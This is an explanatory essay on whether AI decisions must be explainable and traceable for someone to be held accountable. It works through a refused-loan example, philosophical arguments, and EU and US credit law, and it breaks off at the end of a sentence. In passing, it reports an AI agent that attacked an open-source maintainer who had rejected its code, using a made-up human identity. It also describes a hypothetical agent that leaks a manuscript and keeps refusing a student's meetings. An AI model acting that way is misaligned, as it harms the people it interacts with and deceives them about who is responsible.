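# Explainability and traceability as conditions for accountability of AI decisions

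## What accountability, explanation and traceability mean

Accountability for AI decisions concerns who has to answer when a computer system makes or shapes a choice that affects somebody, as when a lender refuses credit or a self-driving car brakes too late. Much of the debate is about two properties, explainability and traceability. A decision is explainable if someone can give the reasons for it in terms a person can understand. It is traceable if someone can use records to follow it back to the data, software and human choices that produced it. Accountability, explainability and traceability are distinct, though policy documents tend to list them together as if each implied the others. People disagree about whether accountability depends on either of the other two.

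### A refused loan

A small invented case helps to keep the terms apart. A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank buys a credit score from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records, and the bureau computes the score with a statistical model. The bureau is thus the *developer*, the organisation that builds the system, and the bank is the *deployer*, the one that uses it to make decisions. Her score comes back as 580. The bank's cut-off is 600, so it refuses. Her file carries two marks that matter: missed payments and a recent move. Someone with access to the model can run the file again without one or both of them, and gets these scores:

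| Missed payments | Recent move | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 640 | loan |
| yes | no | 610 | loan |
| no | yes | 630 | loan |
| yes | yes | 580 | refusal |

The missed payments alone would lower her score by 30 points and the move alone by 10. Together they lower it by 60, which is 20 more than the sum, and without that extra 20-point loss she would have scored exactly the cut-off of 600. Each mark is a *but-for cause* of the refusal, a factor without which it would not have happened, because she would clear 600 if either were removed from her file. The cut-off, which a person at the bank chose, is also a but-for cause.

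### Actor and forum

The most influential definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of the European Union, not computers. Bovens wanted to check whether European institutions were accountable to anyone, so he needed a narrower meaning than the word has as a general term of praise. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever may demand the account, such as a court, a regulator, a journalist or, in some settings, a customer.

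Suppose a regulator takes up the case of the refused loan. The bank must first tell the regulator what happened and why. The regulator can then question the bank, for instance about whether anyone checked how the bureau's model treats people who have just moved. Finally, the regulator passes judgement and may fine the bank. Scholars disagree about whether possible consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because without them the bank is merely volunteering information, but he does not require them to be formal, and bad publicity can be enough. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies this sequence to AI and adds a last step, in which the forum's judgement leads to changes in the system, because Kun sees the purpose of sanctions as improving later behaviour.

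Openness alone does not meet this definition. If the bureau published its model's code, no forum would have to read it and nobody at the bureau would have to answer questions. Good character does not meet the definition either. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call the organisation to account. A bank may have sincere principles about responsible AI but no such arrangement.

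The actor is normally a person or an organisation, not the machine. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) compares being accountable to being a company director, because institutions confer both statuses on those they expect to be able to fill the role. An accountable actor's role is to justify its conduct, submit to judgement and bear consequences. Nobody can sue a credit model or make it feel remorse. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an AI lacks personhood, intent or capacity in law. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) repeats co-author Helen Nissenbaum's earlier comparison of blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the harm but has no intent, and once people have found one explanation for a harm, they tend to underestimate the part humans played in it.

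It is harder to say *which* person or organisation is responsible, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In the loan case, an earlier lender reported the missed payments, and clerks at the bureau matched the report to a file. A modelling team picked the training data, quite possibly using another company's software toolkit, and a committee at the bank settled on 600. Cooper and colleagues describe how fault can lie at one or several stages of such a pipeline. Bias can enter through the data, for example, and grow as developers choose between models. They regard tracing such harms as technically difficult but possible.

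Bovens writes that a forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Courts often choose the organisation, so they don't have to work out who did what inside it. Bovens thinks the individual strategy is the fairest, but it also depends most on a record of each contribution. The amount of traceability needed for accountability therefore depends partly on whom the forum holds to account.

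Sometimes there are too few actors to hold responsible. People usually ascribe responsibility to a machine's operator, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes, but that requires an operator they can find. Nguyen and colleagues examined OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI agent carry out long tasks on its own. One such agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source project who had rejected code it submitted. The agent used a made-up human identity, and its operator could not be identified. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no amount of effort can achieve accountability in an arrangement like this until the arrangement itself changes, which is one version of what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The case most obviously lacked a record tying the agent to a person, which a better explanation of the agent's output would not have supplied.

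### Answering, blame and liability

A person may have to answer for a decision without being at fault for it. Duff (2007), in *Answering for Crime*, builds a theory of criminal law on this difference. For Duff, responsibility is *answerability* to those with the standing to call one to account, and liability is a further question. As Leverick (2009) explains in the review *R.A. Duff, 'Answering for Crime'*, a defendant who pleads self-defence accepts that she must answer for the blow and offers an answer that blocks liability. Duarte D'Almeida, in *O Call Me Not to Justify the Wrong*, objects that this misdescribes how offences differ from defences, which is a narrower claim than rejecting the distinction between answerability and liability. The bank's head of lending may have to give reasons for the refusal whether or not those reasons turn out to be good.

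Cooper and colleagues, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, blame people for harms they caused through faulty action, so whoever assigns blame has to show both causation and fault. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty, and it may or may not depend on fault. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) that under strict liability the injured person need only show that the defendant caused the injury, and the defendant's reasons are irrelevant. If the bank tested the bureau's model with care and set 600 on good evidence, its head of lending still has to answer for the refusal but may deserve no blame. If the missed payments belonged to a stranger with the same name, somebody might owe the applicant compensation even if nobody is to blame.

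Moral philosophers use these words in other senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Gary Watson uses "accountability" for the moral demands people make of one another and their adverse responses when someone falls short, while David Shoemaker ties "answerability" to the evaluative judgements behind an act. Those senses suit people, who have characters and show or fail to show regard for others, but Bovens's institutional sense fits a bank better.

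### What counts as an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as a description, in terms a person can interpret, of how a decision-maker took a particular set of inputs and reached a particular conclusion. They argue that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions. The first is what the main factors were, which in the loan case were the missed payments and the move. The second is whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and here changing either one would have. The third is why two similar cases came out differently. For example, a neighbour with the same missed payments scores 610 and gets the loan because they have not moved recently.

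How easily anyone can give such answers depends on the model. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a short list of rules or the table of four scores above. A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs an outsider can see but whose workings are secret or too complex to follow. If the bureau's whole model were that table and the bureau refused to show it, secrecy alone would make the model a black box to the bank. Complexity is harder to fix than secrecy, because a model that is too complex to follow remains so after it is disclosed.

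When a model is a black box, people fall back on a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, found that some writers use "interpretable" for a property of the model and "explainable" for after-the-fact accounts, while in other sources the two terms largely overlap. Another possible explanation is a language model's *stated reasoning*, or chain of thought, which is the steps it writes out before or with its answer.

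An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the output. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Suppose the bank's letter gives "short credit history" as the reason, although the length of the applicant's history made no difference to her score. She may well believe it. A letter that mentions only the missed payments is better because it gives a but-for cause, but it leaves out the move, a problem she could fix by waiting a year.

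Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, put less weight on faithfulness. For an audit, they treat an AI system as a "proxy actor", without claiming it is a legal or moral person, and treat its written rationales as its account. They reason that a forum judges the explanation it is given, not the unobservable process behind it. But on Bovens's model a forum may also question whether the information is adequate, and a regulator who discovered that credit history played no part would presumably hold the letter against the bank.

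### Two senses of "traceable"

Accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" (Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*). Traceability helps with this, but the word covers both the existence of records and the ability to identify causes from them, and records can exist without anyone being able to do so.

The European Commission's expert group on AI, quoted by Williams and colleagues, defines traceability as keeping track of a system's data, development and deployment, typically through documentation. For the loan, this would mean keeping the file as it stood that day, the model version, the score, the cut-off and the names of those who approved it. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, also asks for an account of how the system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, which should explain why the system behaves as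 it does. Similarly, in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a trace of an AI agent's actions should reveal which step introduced the problem.

Finding a cause from records can be difficult even for the people who built the system. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said it is hard to find the faulty module when a car's perception system misbehaves, and added that each module may work properly and produce strange behaviour only in combination with something else. The loan presents the same problem, because an inspector who tried each mark on its own would see passing scores of 610 and 630 and might conclude that neither mark was to blame.

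The records may also be inadequate. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software and AI systems. None of them records by default a verifiable identity for everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour: the model version, the instructions, the tools, and the retrieval and runtime settings. The survey covers defaults, so a company that switches on extra features may keep better records. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents assign version numbers by default, but what a version number refers to can change. In one system Azarang describes, the release label was wrong for twelve consecutive releases, while every fingerprint computed from the contents was correct. If the bureau's log reads "version 4" and the bureau has since altered version 4, rerunning the applicant's file proves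 little.

In practice, people often merge tracing with explaining. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which proposes a health check for organisations, scores traceability and comprehensibility as one dimension, on the ground that both rest on knowing what a system does and being able to explain it. A single score can mislead, because a decision can be traceable without being explained. Suppose the bureau keeps a sealed copy of the model and the file, and the bank keeps the minutes of the meeting that set 600. Anyone with access can rerun the case and get 580. But if the model has a million internal settings and nobody has tried removing the marks, the decision is still unexplained, even though it is traceable in the record-keeping sense.

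Conversely, a person can have a faithful explanation and no way to trace it to the mistake. In its letter, the bank correctly names both marks and adds that she would have got the loan without either one. She replies that she has never missed a payment. By then the bureau has overwritten her file and replaced the model, so nobody can find out which lender reported the missed payments.

### What each party would want to know

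British guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, summarised by Williams and colleagues, lists six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact on people. The parties to the loan would want different types.

The applicant would want to know which entries on her file counted, whether they are true, what she could change to get a different answer, and whom she can ask for a human review. The bank has a commercial interest in knowing whether the score of 580 is correct and belongs to this applicant, whether people who score just under 600 actually default more often, and who pays if the bureau made a mistake.

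A regulator would focus more on the thousands of people like her than on her own case. It would ask whether the extra 20-point penalty for moving house after missing payments reflects real differences in repayment, whether it falls mostly on some protected group, and whether the bank checks what it buys. A court would focus on her case and ask what happened on that date, who did it, whether it breached a duty, and whether she would have got the loan without the breach. It might decide these questions without learning why the model penalises the combination.

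### Three claims

Discussions of AI accountability often conflate three claims about explanation and tracing. The strongest claim is that they are *necessary*, so that no forum can hold anyone to account for an AI decision unless somebody can explain it or trace it to its causes. One sound counterexample would refute this claim. A second claim is that they are *sufficient*, so that accountability follows once the explanation or the trace exists. The most modest claim is that they *help*, by making accountability more likely, easier or fairer.

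Cooper and colleagues report that supporters of Bovens's framework consider transparency and explainability necessary but not sufficient for accountability. They are insufficient almost by definition, because accountability also requires questioning and consequences, and an applicant could receive a perfect explanation but have no way to question the bank or complain to anyone. Some explanation is necessary by definition, because Bovens requires the actor to explain its conduct, but the conduct in question is the bank's. Its head of lending could explain why the bank bought this score, how it tested it and why it chose 600, without knowing why the model took off 60 points. It is an open question whether a forum also needs to know the reason for that deduction.

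Philosophical argument can settle what the concept of accountability requires. Laws, court cases and investigations can show whether forums have held anyone to account without an explanation or a trace, and whether they have failed to do so even when they had one. Tests of tracing methods and of explanations can settle whether a faithful account is available at all, and experiments can show whether people who receive one judge better. Comparisons of models can measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable. Studies of *machine behaviour*, which observe AI systems in use or audit them by varying the inputs and comparing the outputs, can show how much a forum can establish without looking inside the system.

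## Philosophical arguments for and against requiring explanations

Philosophers disagree about whether a forum needs to know why a credit model took 60 points off an applicant's score, or only why the bank relied on that model. Those who want the model's own reasons usually have an argument like this one in mind:

1. To answer for a decision, someone must give the reasons for it.
2. When a black box makes the decision, the reasons for it are whatever inside the system led to the output.
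3. Nobody can say what those were.
4. Therefore nobody can answer for the decision.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a short version of the argument for requiring explanations. When an AI system causes harm, people must be able to trace its reasoning before they can assign responsibility, much as they must know why a person acted before they can judge how culpable that person is. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the first premise is close to Bovens's definition of accountability. Most critics dispute the two middle premises.

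The dispute is most active in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, analysed 34 publications from 25 journals and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. It identified two philosophers, Luciano Floridi and Alex John London, as figureheads of the debate. Floridi wants to add explainability, which he calls "explicability", to the four traditional principles of biomedical ethics (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice). London puts accuracy first.

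### When people owe an explanation

Defenders of requiring explanations have to say which decisions need one, since nobody thinks they all do. Doshi-Velez and colleagues draw three conditions from social practice and US law: the decision affects someone else, knowing whether it was a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. A gambler who wins at roulette does not have to explain the bet to the casino, because the casino has no recourse and the situation will not recur. But a lender who turned someone down without ever checking her credit report would owe her an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that AI systems be able to explain their decisions wherever the law would require a human to, so that nobody can avoid giving an explanation by using a machine.

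They argue, however, that the reasons for a black box's decision can still be found. A legal explanation typically has to show what part certain factors played, not how signals moved through a human decision-maker's neurons. Someone with access to the system can find this out by rerunning the case with one factor changed, such as race to test whether it affected a refusal, while the company keeps its code secret.

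Testing whether changing one factor would change a decision is harder when the inputs are things like pixels. To test for gender bias in a security system that uses images of faces, one would need a second face identical to the first except in gender. The test also fails if nobody stored the original inputs. A doctor can usually recall her reasons if a patient sues, but an AI system stores only what its designers planned for it to store. People can therefore explain why many black-box systems produced a given output, provided the developers prepared for the question.

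In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that the applicant has her own interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent her interests and values to the people who make decisions about her and to adapt her conduct to their rules. Opacity threatens this interest most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanations of how the rules produce outcomes and what justifies the rules, and that institutions can provide these explanations without an excessive burden. For example, an applicant who knows that a recent move counts against her can wait a year before reapplying, and if she also knows why it counts, she can argue that it shouldn't.

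General information about the system would serve part of this interest. Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that people can protest against a system as a whole if they know its goals, error rates and biases. But such information is little help to someone who accepts the system but thinks it went wrong in her case.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most versions of the right to an explanation, including one that covers specific bureaucratic decisions. They accept, however, that explanations sometimes serve important purposes.

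### The responsibility gap

Another argument that nobody can answer for what a learning machine does starts from the conditions for moral responsibility. Philosophers commonly hold people morally responsible only if, roughly, they could have foreseen what would happen (the knowledge condition) and had some control over it (the control condition). Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator bears responsibility for what a machine does. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that the makers of a learning machine cannot predict its future behaviour, even in principle, and so nobody could rightly hold them responsible or liable for it. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap* that traditional concepts cannot bridge.

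*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) reports Ewuoso's argument that doctors cannot be fully accountable for decisions they make with a black-box system, because they lack control over the decision and awareness of its consequences. Some writers in the 2025 review argue that a doctor is liable for the errors of a system she cannot interpret, yet cannot justify overruling it because it gives her no reasoning to refute. Their opponents reply that doctors already rely on MRI scanners whose workings they cannot explain, and that the system's output is only one part of a wider assessment.

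The responsibility gap is a poor argument for explanations, though, because Matthias's worry is about prediction. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist in a crash its manufacturer could not have foreseen. A perfect explanation produced a year later would not change that. A manufacturer can also predict much of what its cars will do without being able to explain any one output. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software once took the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Probably nobody predicted that particular mistake, but a company that tests its cars can predict that some mistakes of this sort will happen, and roughly how often. An explanation would help with the gap only if it came early enough for engineers to anticipate the failure.

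Whether the gap exists is also disputed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create one, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. In any case, the gap mainly concerns blame and liability, and a company may have to answer a regulator's questions about a crash even if it deserves no blame.

### Accuracy instead of reasons

London draws on the history of medicine to argue for putting accuracy first. As *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts the argument, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although nobody is sure why it works. Theories can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely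 to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London argues that a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance of some offsetting benefit.

The drug examples support a weaker claim than this. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot say how it works, but she can say that she prescribed it because her patient has a mood disorder and lithium helps people who have it. If a model supplies the diagnosis, she has evidence that the model is usually right, but she may have no other reason to think that this patient has this disease. One reply, in the 2025 review, is that doctors already diagnose illnesses with no known cause, and diagnose others only by ruling out the alternatives. That is a fair point about causes, but a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can at least list the illnesses she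 ruled out.

Durán and Jongsma support the accuracy view with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. As Buijsman explains it, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose that an AI system recommends because the system is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Reliability requires more than a good test score. A model that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test and still be unreliable, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Critics doubted whether reliability is enough for trust, and Durán and Jongsma take up this worry in *Response to our reviewers*. Accountability raises a more specific problem. A patient who received the wrong dose may accept that the system is usually right, but as Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe, evidence about overall performance cannot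 establish blame or innocence for a particular decision.

Buijsman also argues against the accuracy view by its own standard. Patients and applicants need the final decision to be right, and in high-stakes settings a person usually makes that decision with the model's help. In one experiment he cites, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for a control group without the system, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, recruiters with a more accurate assistant put in less effort and did worse than recruiters with a less accurate one.

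Hatherley and colleagues add that people are more prone to reject a good algorithm when they find it opaque, so preferring accurate black boxes could be a lethal prejudice too. They wrote in 2022 that even the most accurate medical systems had not been shown to benefit patients. Since then, a Swedish breast screening study described by Buijsman has found that one radiologist and an AI system, working independently, detected a larger share of cancers than the usual two radiologists. This comes closer to showing a benefit for patients than a laboratory accuracy score does, but it still does not measure their health.

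These replies show that accuracy is not enough, but it is less clear that explanations are what is missing. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds of explanation improved people's decisions little or not at all when researchers tested them. He puts his hope in better explanations, which reduced over-reliance in a few studies. It is also unsettled how much accuracy, if any, is lost by requiring explanations. The 2025 review points out that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best model of any kind. The difference could be zero, and only measurements on actual models can show how large it is.

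### The double standard

Human reasons are opaque too. Zerilli and co-authors, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and hide this by inventing rationalisations afterwards. If a loan officer may justify a refusal with a reason she has unknowingly made up, it seems unfair to demand the true cause of a machine's refusal. The law does not always require people to give reasons either. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that nobody can compel jurors to explain why they believed a witness, partly for fear that public accountability would push them towards popular but legally incorrect verdicts.

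Hatherley and colleagues find this a powerful objection to banning opaque systems, but not to preferring interpretable ones. Equal treatment also may not favour the machine. A bank that has kept its records can rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a loan officer's decision. Machines also don't face the social pressure that justifies protecting jurors. If AI systems can give better explanations than people, it may be reasonable to expect more of them.

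Jocelyn Maclure's reply to the double-standard objection appeals to *public reason*, an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Roughly, those who exercise power must justify it with public reasons that the people affected could accept. According to Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Maclure grants that individual humans are opaque but thinks that their institutions make up for it. A judge's private motives may be obscure, but courts hold hearings, publish reasons and allow appeals. Maclure sees nothing comparable for black boxes, and wants the law to require organisations to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities.

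Da Silva thinks the public reason argument fails on either reading. If public reason requires knowing how the tool works, it requires something that health systems have never needed to approve a drug. If it requires only good reasons for allowing the tool, institutions can already supply them. A medical AI system may have to pass an ethics board, clinical trials, a regulator's review of safety and effectiveness and, in a public health system, an assessment of whether it is worth paying for. People can inspect and challenge the reasons at each stage. Da Silva admits that these checks have gaps and that some tools escape them, and defends only opaque tools that have passed rigorous testing and, among those, at least the ones that pose a fairly low risk.

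This seems right about the decision to approve a tool. It is less convincing about what the tool then does to one patient, because the appeals Maclure has in mind are against particular decisions.

### Other means to the same ends

If explanations are valuable because of what they achieve, other things might achieve it as well. Krishnan, whose argument Buijsman summarises, considers three purposes. Decision-makers need justification for relying on a system, and its reliability provides that. Society needs to detect discrimination, which it can do by comparing outcomes across groups. People also need to reconcile their own judgement with the system's output when the two conflict, and Krishnan thinks knowing which features the system used is enough for this. The argument about discrimination is the most persuasive, since researchers have found bias in systems that nobody could explain. The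 argument about disagreement is the weakest, because lists of important features are among the explanations that have done little to improve people's decisions.

Krishnan's list of purposes omits letting people contest a decision, which is Buijsman's best counterexample. What the applicant who was refused a loan needs depends on her complaint. If she says she never missed a payment, she needs to see her file, and somebody needs to trace the entry to its source. If she says the model is biased against people like her, she needs statistics. Neither complaint requires anyone to know how the model works. But she might accept every fact on the file and still object to the reasoning. Perhaps she moved house for a better job and thinks it absurd to treat that as a warning sign. She cannot make this objection unless she knows that the move counted against her, and Buijsman can find no good alternative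 to an explanation here.

One proposal he considers would let her suggest a different rule, and the system would then try to show that its own rule was better overall. But if the model is opaque, nobody is sure what its existing rule is, so it would be hard to say what her alternative changes.

### Reasons for using the system

The weakest premise in the argument for requiring explanations is that the reasons for a decision lie inside the system. When a bank refuses a loan because of a model's credit score, the bank makes the decision, and its head of lending can give the bank's reasons for relying on the score. The bank may have checked the scores against five years of repayments, found that people who scored below 600 defaulted far more often, and compared the model with two others before choosing it. The regulator can question these reasons, and they may turn out to be bad, but none of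 them is about what happened inside the model.

A lottery shows even more clearly that someone can account for a decision without fully explaining it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a lottery can be shown to be fair by checking that it followed a certain process, although nobody can fully explain how the random numbers came out. If a school allocates places by lottery, the head teacher can fully account for a child missing out without being able to say why that child's number wasn't drawn.

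A credit score, unlike a lottery ticket, is supposed to be about the applicant. An applicant rejected for scoring below 600 may complain that she would have repaid. Telling her that most people with such scores would not doesn't answer this complaint. The bank has good reasons for its policy, and she could agree with all of them and still lack a reason that applies to her.

The bank could give her an explanation without opening the black box if a person decided her case afresh. Buijsman argues more generally that people need an explanation of the decision, which need not include an explanation of the AI system. He places Robbins among those who had earlier focused on decisions and the people they affect. Zerilli and colleagues describe an insurer whose AI system approves claims that score above a threshold. Employees assess all the others without its help, so a person can give reasons for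 every rejection. In another example, an AI system for sepsis suggests which tests to run, and the doctor can then explain the diagnosis from the test results alone.

This is a good solution where it fits, but it rules out the common arrangement in which a score largely determines the outcome. It also leaves unexplained how the insurer's system selects who has to wait for a human assessment, and a customer whose claims are always held for one might want to know why.

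Even if the bank explains the score faithfully, it must still justify the refusal. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explanations, which describe why someone reached a judgement, from justifications, which show why it was a good one. If the bank tells the applicant that the model took off points for missed payments and a recent move, she knows why she scored 580 but not whether those are good grounds for refusing her. Only the bank can argue that they are. This counts against the claim that explanations are sufficient, which few people in this debate defend. Bagave and colleagues describe explainability as a tool for accountability, not a standalone solution.

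### Paying without explaining

A forum sometimes imposes consequences without asking for reasons. Under strict liability, for example, it is enough that the defendant caused the injury. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite US product liability, under which someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without the court considering how the manufacturer chose the design. The rule is meant to place the burden of testing on manufacturers, who have the expertise for it.

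Suppose a self-driving car brakes too late and injures a pedestrian. Nobody ever finds out why, but a court makes the manufacturer pay. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that accountability requires explanation. A defender of that claim could reply that compensation is not accountability, which on Bovens's definition requires the actor to explain and justify its conduct. The reply works if the manufacturer simply pays. But if the manufacturer fights the case, it has to appear before a forum, answer questions about whether its car caused the injury, and accept the judgement. That is a limited form of accountability, and it does not require anyone to explain the car's behaviour. The example is a weaker objection to requiring traceability, because the pedestrian still has to link the injury to this manufacturer's car.

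Strict liability works here because a broken leg is an injury no matter why the car braked late. A refused loan is not always a wrong, because banks may refuse people who are unlikely to repay. A court that ordered compensation for every refusal would in effect abolish lending standards. To find out whether a particular refusal wronged the applicant, the court would have to ask whether the score was mistaken or relied on something it shouldn't have, so it would need to know the reasons for the refusal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues similarly think that strict liability suits problems where people can define a bad outcome completely, and that explanation suits those where the objectives are unclear and the inputs might be wrong.

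Strict liability also applies regardless of fault. A careful manufacturer and a reckless one pay the same for the same broken leg, and the payment does not show whether the car's designers or a supplier made the mistake. Anyone who wants to blame the right person or prevent the mistake from happening again has to investigate further.

### Answering without fault

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of strict liability from paying for harm to answering for it. Its hypothetical example is a research group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or it turns down one meeting after another, each time for a sensible reason, until a student has gone without supervision. The leader foresaw none of this and controlled none of the individual actions, so on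 Matthias's view her case would fall into the responsibility gap.

Baum and colleagues say that the leader must answer for the leak anyway. Her role obliges her to guard against harms of this type, and she had the chance to do so when she wrote the agent's instructions and reviewed its work. They call this strict moral answerability because it holds whether or not she was at fault. David Shoemaker has objected to such views, arguing that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that nobody has this opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The leader had no chance to stop that particular email, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaking. This reply is plausible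 for leaks, which anyone would expect from time to time, but it would be harder to defend for a type of harm that nobody had thought of.

If they are right, the student is entitled to an answer even when the leader cannot reconstruct which considerations the agent weighed. The leader may be able to justify or excuse what happened, or show that the agent did not cause the harm. If not, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise. Being unable to explain the system therefore does not cancel the duty to answer for it, which contradicts the conclusion of the argument for requiring explanations. But the answer is worse without an explanation, and "I don't know why it did that, and I'm sorry" will not satisfy many students.

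Baum and colleagues still want the system to keep enough of the agent's reasoning for someone to check each action against the instructions, and they would postpone high-risk uses of agents that cannot meet such standards. So they treat good records as a condition for using an agent, even though the duty to answer holds without those records.

Their account covers one person who supervises one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it extends to institutions, so it does not yet apply to the bank, and it leaves open who should pay compensation. They also warn that readable records alone are not enough to let anyone contest what an agent did. The student also needs a recognised right to demand an answer, and the time and means to pursue it.

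## What laws require: explanations, records or liability without either

A student whose supervisor's AI agent keeps turning down her meetings may be unable to make anyone answer for it. A loan applicant is usually better placed, because legislators in Europe and the US have given her rights against the organisations involved. These laws show what legislators thought accountability requires, though they may have been wrong. They have mostly required explanations for decisions about credit and jobs. The EU has also required records for high-risk AI systems in general. It makes manufacturers pay for physical injury even when nobody can explain what the product did.

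### Explaining an automated decision in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. When a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how scholars split over whether the GDPR created a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed.

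The word "solely" seemed to exclude cases like the refused loan, in which a bureau computes the score and a bank makes the decision. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores but did not itself grant or refuse credit. The court held that producing a score is already an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The bank in the example turns down everyone below 600, so the bureau's score of 580 would almost certainly count, and the bureau would owe the applicant an explanation even though she has never dealt with it.

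On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. One suitable way is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) treats this as part of what the court requires, but in the press release it is only a suggestion.

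The word "actually" is important because it means the court requires a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that if the real profiling gave one result and the agency told the customer another, the agency has to explain the real one.

The court also held that an agency cannot satisfy the GDPR by handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible.

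Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that particular case and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The customer may never see the secret part, but the authority or court will see it and can question the company about it.

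The court's reasoning is the strongest legal support for the claim that explanation is necessary. The court held that the information is meant to let people exercise their rights to express their views and contest the decision, and that they need an explanation to do so. But this reasoning applies only to automated decisions with significant effects.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out the details. The lender must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". If it used a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored and must include every factor that was a principal reason. One purpose is to discourage discrimination,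 since a lender free to give any innocuous reason could hide a refusal based on race. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also bars lenders from telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain its decisions. It withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but the duty to explain remains in force.

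The rules would probably treat possible replies to the loan applicant as follows:

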